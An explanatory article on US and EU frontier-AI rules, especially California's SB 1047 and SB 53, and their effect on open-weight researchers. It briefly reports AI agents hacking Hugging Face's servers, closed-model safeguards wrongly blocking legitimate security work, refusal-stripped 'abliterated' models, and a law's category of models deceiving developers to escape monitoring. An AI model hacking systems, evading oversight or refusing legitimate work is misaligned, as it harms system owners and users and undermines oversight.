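# Open-source AI and the dispute over whether frontier-model rules hurt independent researchers

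## Background: open weights, compute thresholds and the researchers concerned

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on the developers of the most powerful AI models, and the US federal government had a short-lived rule before any of them. These rules apply above a threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue or costs. A developer above the threshold may have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or submit to an audit. Most academics, nonprofit groups, hobbyists and small firms that study AI train nothing near that size, but many of them work on large models that richer companies have put online for anyone to download. Critics say the rules will cut off the supply of these models or burden small developers directly. Defenders say the thresholds exempt independent researchers and may even protect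 them.

### What a developer hands over with the weights

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights (or parameters), which determine the model's output for a given input. During training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. If the developer instead publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, it is open-weight.

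Someone who has a model's weights can do several things that a customer of a closed service cannot. She can inspect the model, for instance by recording which internal values change when it receives a certain kind of question. She can fine-tune it, or train it further on her own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that this takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. She can run the model on her own machines, so that patient records or bank data never leave the building. She can also keep the same version for years, whereas a closed service may change or retire a model at any time, after which an experiment on it may be impossible to repeat.

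Closed models can also block legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

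Releasing a model's weights shifts much of the control over it from the developer to the people who download it. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what. It also cannot take the weights back. A hosting site may delete them, but people who have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral once released a model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer cannot patch existing copies either, so if someone finds a flaw, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

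Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards on a closed service run on the server, outside the model, so they are not included in the downloaded file. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Mistral gave this warning about its own Large 4 model. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals someone has removed. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can watch for this and respond.

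A developer can also compromise between the two sorts of release by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or by widening access in stages and checking for problems at each stage.

### Open-weight is not open-source

Mistral Large 4 is a current open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Newspapers and politicians often call any such release "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning.

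The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some of the data itself may stay private. The organisation explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing the records. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licences. Legal definitions do not always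 match this one.

Olmo 3, a model family from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), meets the stricter standard in substance. Ai2 released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) along with the weights, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The release uses Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data information the Open Source Initiative asks for. Fully open releases can still be large. In September 2026, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released models of up to 375 billion parameters with their data, code and checkpoints, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases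 fully open-source models with training data, code*.

The difference matters because some research questions need more than weights. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study by Arb Research and several universities that used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Researchers could not have shown this with the weights alone. So if a law made a large company stop publishing weights, researchers who fine-tune or inspect them would lose much more than those who study training data, because most big releases never gave the second group what they need.

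### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations, that is, arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). For the language models in question a simple estimate is good enough for most purposes:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

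The largest of the small research models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released in November 2026, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 8.5 × 10^22 operations. The best-known American threshold, 10^26, is more than a thousand times higher. Ai2 needed about a week on 128 top-end chips for the main part of the training, and at that pace the same chips would take over twenty years to reach 10^26.

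For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the active parameters, because the model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for any one token. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a training compute of 6 × 10^24. Using the total parameter count would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

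A compute threshold probably appeals to lawmakers because it lets them impose duties before a model is released. Developers can estimate compute before training from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute also tracks cost, because more operations require more chips, so a high threshold picks out rich developers without a separate test of wealth.

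Training compute roughly tracks capability. Ai2 trained five Olmicro models with one recipe, and a trend line through the four smaller ones predicted the benchmark score of the largest to within 0.3 points. The relation is much looser across model families. SmolLM3, from another developer, scores almost the same as the largest Olmicro (56.7 against 56.5) but used more than twice the training compute, calculated with the same formula. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a different level of ability from year to year.

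### Five kinds of researcher

The term "independent researchers" covers people whose work has little in common, so an argument that is right about some of them can be wrong about others.

Fine-tuners start from weights that someone else trained. They may be hobbyists, doctoral students or small firms. NTIA gives the example of a developer who turns a general model into a therapy chatbot and adds filters for harmful mental-health content. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run. People who only inspect weights, without training anything, also rely on weights trained by others, so both groups need someone to keep publishing good ones.

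An academic group may train small models from scratch to study how they learn. The smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-chip machine. By the formula, its full training takes about 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. These groups rely more on published code, data and recipes than on flagship models.

Nonprofits that train mid-sized models are another group. Ai2 is the obvious example, and its Olmo 3 comes in versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Such nonprofits have engineers and substantial computing budgets, and they want to build larger models, so they have reason to care where a threshold will be in a few years as well as where it is today.

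Start-ups that release near-frontier weights are the group closest to the compute threshold. One of them, Mistral, raised $3.3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $24 billion, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, and only Claude Opus 5.5 beat its Large 4 model in one blind coding test. Mistral is small compared with OpenAI or Google but large compared with a university department, so sympathy for academic researchers does not automatically extend to it.

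Outside testers of closed models don't train or download models. They look for dangerous abilities or faulty safeguards through the same interface as any customer, unless the developer grants them more access, and the developer can close their accounts. NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for exhaustive testing, so these testers start at a disadvantage. A law requiring large developers to publish their test results or admit auditors might well help them.

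A rule can affect any of these people directly, by requiring them to file a report, write a safety plan or pay for an audit. It can also affect them indirectly, through the large developers. If a duty makes a company delay its open weights, release a weaker model or release nothing, people who fine-tune those models lose material to work with, even if no law applies to them directly. Ai2 makes a related point when it writes that universities, nonprofits and smaller labs rely on open models and data because they cannot reproduce them from scratch. Ai2 has a stake in the matter because it builds such models, but the dependence is real. Direct effects are easy to check by reading the statute and doing the arithmetic, but indirect effects are much harder to check because companies also withhold models for commercial reasons and seldom explain which reason was decisive.

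### The first American rule, and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the first US reporting rule for large models. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were, broadly, general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their current and planned training activities, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

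Until the department settled on technical criteria, the duty applied above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was far lower, at 10^23. That is only a little more than the compute of the largest Olmicro, so 128 such chips would reach it in a little over a week. However, the model-reporting duty referred to "companies", while the duty to report very large computing clusters also covered individuals and other organisations. A university group with a biology model could therefore exceed the threshold and still argue fairly that the duty did not apply to it.

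The rule barely affected existing work on general models. According to Meyer and Tsang's 2024 law-firm note, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations as of April 2024. The order also left companies free to publish weights, but it told the Commerce Department to consult the public on whether the government should intervene. That consultation drew 332 written comments and led to the NTIA report of July 2024.

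NTIA assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. When considering restrictions, it counted only the risk that future releases would add to that of weights already in circulation, since no one can recall those. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act.

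Advocates of open models like to cite the first half of that advice. The second half included compulsory audits and disclosures "if appropriate", for open and closed models alike, and left open the option of limiting access later. NTIA also acknowledged a weakness in watching and waiting. Most research examines models that are already out, so proof of a danger might arrive only after the release that created it. As one remedy, NTIA proposed measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones, which would give some warning. Mozilla has since put that lag at about 4.4 months, which gives a government little time to notice a problem, agree on it and act.

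President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 items in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The 10^26 figure outlasted the order. California's legislature had already used it in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill with much heavier duties.

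## SB 1047: the California bill that set the terms of the dispute

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on 7 February 2024, about three months after President Biden signed his executive order. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

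The bill never became law, but most of the current arguments about open models and frontier rules took shape in the debate over it. That debate is hard to follow because the bill kept changing. *Bill Texts*, on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, lists twelve versions, ten of them amended, so a letter from the spring and one from August may concern quite different rules.

### What the February text required

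The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which applied to "covered models". A model was covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train in 2024. A model trained with far less compute was also covered if someone could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. The bill also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

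This performance test set no minimum for compute or spending. As training methods improved, a start-up or a well-funded nonprofit could have matched the best models of 2024 cheaply and still have been covered by the bill.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to use a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. Any other developer had to protect the weights against theft, be able to carry out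 a "full shutdown", write a safety and security protocol, and test the model after training.

Before release, the developer also had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative of it, and to set requirements for people who made derivatives. A "derivative model" was any copy of the model, modified or not, or any combination of it with other software. A company that published weights therefore took on duties about every copy in circulation, including copies held by people it did not know. The drafters did not explain what a reasonable safeguard would be for weights that anyone can fine-tune.

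The bill neither exempted open-weight models nor set special rules for them. The February text defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" but used the term only to set up an advisory committee.

### How the legislature rewrote it

Most of the changes that mattered to open developers came in June and in the weeks before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explains the June amendments one by one. The committee supported the bill but agreed with critics on several points and proposed new wording. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went further toward meeting the critics' objections.

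| | February text | June committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model is covered if | over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Fine-tuned model is a new covered model if | no such rule | at least 3 × 10^25 operations | at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown reaches | all copies and derivatives in the hands of "a person" | the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | models and derivatives the developer controls |
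| Safety plan must provide | reasonable assurance | reasonable assurance | reasonable care |
| Outside audits | where appropriate | compulsory from 2028 | every year from 2026 |

The dollar figures covered only the cost of computing, not salaries. That cost was based on average cloud prices when training started, so a company could not avoid the bill's requirements by using its own chips.

The committee also abolished the self-certified exemption, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers had to decide whether a model was safe enough to be exempt before training it, but could not test it until it was trained. The committee accepted that this was confusing, and responded by putting every covered model under the full set of duties. That removed an option that might have suited open developers. The February text had let a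 developer claim the exemption for a model weaker than one already found safe, and companies that release weights are often a few months behind the leaders.

### Answering for strangers' changes

Critics thought it unfair to hold the original developer responsible for what other people did to its published weights. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argues that fine-tuning could introduce almost anything, so no developer could promise that a model would stay harmless after others modified it. The Alliance represents companies and universities that work with open models, including Meta and IBM. Its statement is undated, but it refers to the limited duty exemption and "similar performance" test in the 16 April version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

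Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made a related complaint in a letter to Wiener on 8 August, when the 3 July version of the bill was current. (EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and releases open models.) They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to type a ransom note. The comparison is a bit too easy, since a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities and the bill was about harms that a model caused or enabled. They also objected more specifically to the requirement that developers name tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original model. It is hard to see how anyone could design such tests for changes that other people have not yet thought of.

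The Assembly committee had much the same worry. Under its own June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became its new developer and took over responsibility for it. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The threshold was nearly a third of the compute needed for a model to be covered, so the original developer had to answer for a great deal of other people's training. The committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

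It supported the doubt with a rough comparison. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is one fine-tuning token for every 65 million tokens of original training. Because a compute threshold only identifies fine-tuners with big budgets, it cannot show which ones make a safe model dangerous.

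Under the final text, the developer no longer had to provide assurance about derivatives but still had to take reasonable care that they did not cause or materially enable a critical harm. The legislature also excluded harms that the developer's own creation or release of the model had not materially enabled. The AI Alliance had asked for all duties to be limited to cases where the developer had control. The final text applied that limit to cybersecurity, incident reports and shutdown, but not to the care a developer had to take before release.

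Supporters of the bill did not want that last limit. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom about the final text. They argued that the cost of a disaster should fall on those best placed to prevent it, and that leaving all responsibility to whoever uses the model fails when that person is a criminal with no regard for the law. This is a fair reply to the claim that developers should bear no responsibility, but it is less of an answer to the committee's concern about whether a developer could meet that responsibility.

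### Shutting down a model after release

The shutdown duty alarmed open developers more than anything else in the bill. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer within the custody, control or possession of "a person", but did not specify which person. The duty was feasible if this meant the developer, because a company can switch off its own machines, but impossible for open weights if it meant anyone who held a copy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the version of 20 March, called the duty a "kill switch".

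The AI Alliance interpreted the shutdown duty as covering all derivative models and asked how a developer could shut down a model that other people had downloaded. It concluded that the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level, although it acknowledged that no open model had yet used 10^26 operations in training.

Wiener's first fix, in the bill by 5 June, was a clumsy clause excluding models handed over under certain kinds of licence. The Chamber of Commerce found it unnecessarily hard to interpret. The Assembly committee replaced it with wording that let a developer put the shutdown capability in the hardware running the model rather than in the model itself, and that excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The June text still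 listed "a covered model" without mentioning the developer's control, which the final text added.

This amendment fully met the objection. The developer had to be able to stop its own training runs and the copies it controlled, but not a copy on a stranger's laptop. The objection persisted. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the current wave of AI, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that a mandatory kill switch would devastate the open-source community because people would hesitate to build on programs that might be deleted. That fear was reasonable under the February text, but the requirement had stopped covering derivatives outside the developer's control weeks before she wrote.

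Other duties fit awkwardly with open weights. The final text required the developer to keep its safety protocol and test records for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. A company can start the five-year period by withdrawing a closed model. Published weights may stay available indefinitely, so their developer might have had to keep the documents forever, even long after moving on to better models.

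### Whether start-ups would cross the threshold

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face predicted that start-ups, researchers and academic institutions would soon exceed the threshold. They also objected that, from 2027, a new state agency would have wide discretion over it.

This objection would have been strong against the February text because of the performance test. But by August the $100 million condition had been in the bill for at least two months, and the organisations did not mention it. The agency could change the number of operations, but, as the Assembly committee stressed, only the legislature could change the dollar figure.

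The two conditions coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, at which 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. At that price, the largest of Ai2's Olmicro models, which used 8.5 × 10^22 operations, would have cost about $85,000, less than a thousandth of the limit. If computing became ten times cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would cost only $10 million, and a developer would have to exceed 10^27 operations to be covered. Cheaper computing would thus have raised the real threshold, the opposite of the fear expressed in the letter. The committee noticed this too but, unlike the critics, worried that a dangerous model might one day cost too little to be covered.

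The gap was smaller for fine-tuning. At the same price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million condition in the final text would have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds. From 2027, however, the agency could have lowered the compute figure for fine-tuning, and the $10 million condition would have been the only fixed protection. A start-up with billions in funding might spend that much on fine-tuning, but no doctoral student does.

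The critics got some of the process changes they wanted. They had asked that the agency update the criteria regularly and consult academics, civil society and open-source developers. The final text required annual updates, subject to approval by a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community and two for academics. It also removed the Frontier Model Division, the agency whose latitude had worried them, and gave its rule-making power to an existing agency.

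### Standards, penalties and the decision to release

A developer unsure what the law requires may decide it is safest not to publish weights at all. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face pointed to the phrase "reasonable assurance" as the main source of doubt. Under the bill, the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty, but the text did not specify how much assurance was enough.

The final text replaced it with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. The academics welcomed this, noting that AI developers owe such a duty under existing law. The legislature also listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how faithfully it was followed.

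The final text also reduced the penalties. The February text allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, even if no harm had followed. The final text kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of computing, and only when a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award compensation and punitive damages. An annual statement signed by a senior officer replaced the threat of perjury charges.

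These were large concessions, but the final text could still have made open release riskier than closed release. One factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care was whether its protocol was inferior to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Most of those developers would have been closed companies, which can monitor users and block accounts. A company releasing an open model could not have been sure that a court would allow for this difference.

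The bill did not hold a developer responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. If one company had already published weights from which anyone could obtain a dangerous recipe, a second company whose model supplied the same recipe could not have defended itself by arguing that the recipe was already public. On NTIA's view of marginal risk, the earlier release would have counted in the second company's favour.

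The academics did not deny that the bill might discourage some releases, and they thought it should. They wrote that many of them worked with open weights every day and valued them for research, but that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so academic opinion was divided.

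They also argued that liability would deter a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. But a developer might think its model is safe and still fear years of litigation over an unfamiliar standard. Most of the benefit of open weights also goes to people who download them for free, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh the developer's small share. Liability may therefore prevent some good releases as well as reckless ones.

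Nobody knows how many good open releases the bill would have stopped. The AI Alliance warned that compliance costs might discourage open releases and deprive smaller companies of models to build on, but it named no planned release that the bill would have stopped. It could hardly have named one, since no open model was yet large enough to be covered.

### A university group fine-tunes a covered model

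Suppose a company trains a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, it costs $120 million, so the model is covered under both texts. The company publishes the weights, and a group at a private university fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text. This takes 6 × 10^20 operations and costs about $600 at the same price. Even if very inefficient use of its machines raised the cost twentyfold, the group would spend $12,000.

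The example works only if the university is private. Both texts placed duties on a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental" organisation, so a state university could argue that the duties did not apply to it.

Under the February text, the group's model would have counted as a derivative. Nearly all the main duties fell on developers of covered models that were not derivatives, so the group would not have had to make a safety determination, write a protocol or certify anything each year. It is less clear whether the group would have had to report safety incidents. The text required any "developer" to report incidents affecting a covered model within 72 hours, and it defined a developer as anyone who created or owned a model, except users and people who built applications on models obtained from others. A cautious university lawyer might therefore have told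 the group to be ready to report. The group would also have had to meet any conditions the company imposed on makers of derivatives.

The company's position was much harder. It needed safeguards against misuse of every version of the model, including the group's, unless it could show that even expert fine-tuning would not bring out a hazardous capability. On the stricter reading of "full shutdown", it also had to be able to switch off the group's copy, which sat on a university computer. The most likely result was that the company would decide not to publish the weights, so the group would never get them.

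Under the final text, the group is not a developer. Its fine-tuning would need 50,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which with this model would mean training on 5 trillion tokens, and it costs far less than $10 million. The group therefore does not have to provide a safety plan, audit or report. If it rents its computing, the cloud company does not have to investigate it, because that duty applies only to customers who use enough computing to train a covered model.

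The company must still publish a safety protocol, pay for an annual audit, assess the model before release, and consider how people might modify it. It does not have to report incidents that affect the group's copy or be able to shut that copy down.

The final text listed the kinds of copy that counted as "covered model derivatives", and the only fine-tuned copies it included were those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Under a literal reading, the group's $600 version is not a derivative, so the company's duties about derivatives do not apply to it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, because cheap fine-tuning was exactly what had worried the Assembly committee. The omission would not have helped the company much either, because if someone used the group's version to cause a disaster, the attorney general could still argue that the original model had materially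 enabled it and that the company had been careless in releasing it.

The bill never put much direct burden on the group, even in its February version. The amendments helped the group mainly by making it more feasible for the company to publish the weights.

### Wiener's offer to researchers, and the veto

Wiener presented himself as a supporter of open models. In an open letter to AI developers, which Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face quoted back to him, he called open sourcing "a critical driver of innovation and security" in software. His bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which he told the Assembly committee would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. The three organisations welcomed the plan but opposed much of the rest of the bill. The plan would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded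 it. The February text called for consultants to create the cluster, but the final text called only for a consortium to design a framework for it.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

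According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use, so it would have missed small models in dangerous settings and overregulated large models in harmless ones. He did not give harm to open source as his reason.

Independent researchers had little reason to welcome that reasoning, because the size test kept them out of the bill. A law without one could cover a hospital laboratory with a small diagnostic model, or the hobbyist who fine-tuned it. The AI Alliance had recommended regulating high-risk applications rather than model development, which would have relieved Meta of its duties as a developer but might have created new ones for people who used its models. California's legislature still used a size test when it passed SB 53 a year later, with the threshold again at 10^26 operations.

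## What US laws and drafts require since SB 1047

Senator Wiener followed SB 1047 with a much lighter bill, SB 53, which he introduced on 7 January 2025. In September the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and two members of Congress have drafted a federal version.

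SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish certain documents, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no duty of care over what others do with a model. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the legislature removed that requirement.

### California's two tiers

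The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, known in the law as frontier models. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many tasks, so a model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside the law at any size. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner.

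Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers already publish much of this in a "model card", the document that usually accompanies a release, and a model card with these details satisfies the law. Someone who knows the model could probably write the report in an afternoon.

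Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Few events qualify, because three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. These are a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and tampering with or theft of the weights that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model giving expert help with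 a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading control.

The remaining lower-tier duties are modest. A frontier developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and it must tell those staff their rights.

Only large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about those it finds, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send summaries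 of any assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists publishing risk summaries as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute requires it only of large ones.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller one that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it. An employee could still sue it for retaliation and, if successful, recover legal fees.

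### Whether a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 counts the compute of the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs.) Read alone, this provision could alarm anyone who works with open weights. The university group in the earlier example fine-tunes a published model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations with 6 × 10^20 of its own. The total exceeds 10^26, so the group's version is a frontier model.

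The group is still not a frontier developer. That definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the group has used less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The original run could arguably count toward the group's total whoever paid for it, but then the words about what the person has used would have no effect. That reading would also make hobbyists frontier developers, even though the law's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

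A fine-tuner therefore becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, over three times the 3 × 10^25 in SB 1047. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the result is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on the model. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have crossed the threshold.

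### Published weights under SB 53

SB 53 has no exemption or separate rules for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so a company that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report, just as it would when opening a closed service. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can let independent testers examine the weights before release without first publishing the report.

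The only security provision about weights requires large developers to say how they protect "unreleased" ones, so publishing weights is not a security failure. A developer also has no duty to monitor downloaded copies, because the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. It is less clear whether someone else's fine-tuned copy still counts as one of the developer's own frontier models under the reporting rule. A cautious developer would report a disaster involving such a copy anyway, since the report need only be short.

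SB 53 also keeps SB 1047's awkward rule on public information. A developer assessing catastrophic risk may disregard information that is already public, unless its only other source is a foundation model, such as an earlier open-weight release.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must consult academics, the open-source community and others, then recommend updates to the definitions, which only the legislature can adopt. The law also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, but again only as a plan that depends on later funding.

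### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that it also counted some smaller models as frontier models if a developer had spent at least $5 million to "distill" them, or train them to reproduce a frontier model's abilities. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both tests and copies California's definitions almost word for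 word, including the clause that protects fine-tuners.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that it has the same two tiers as California's law.

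On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft keeps the two tiers but adds a minimum revenue threshold to the lower one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | in force | takes effect 1 January 2027 | takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | draft only |
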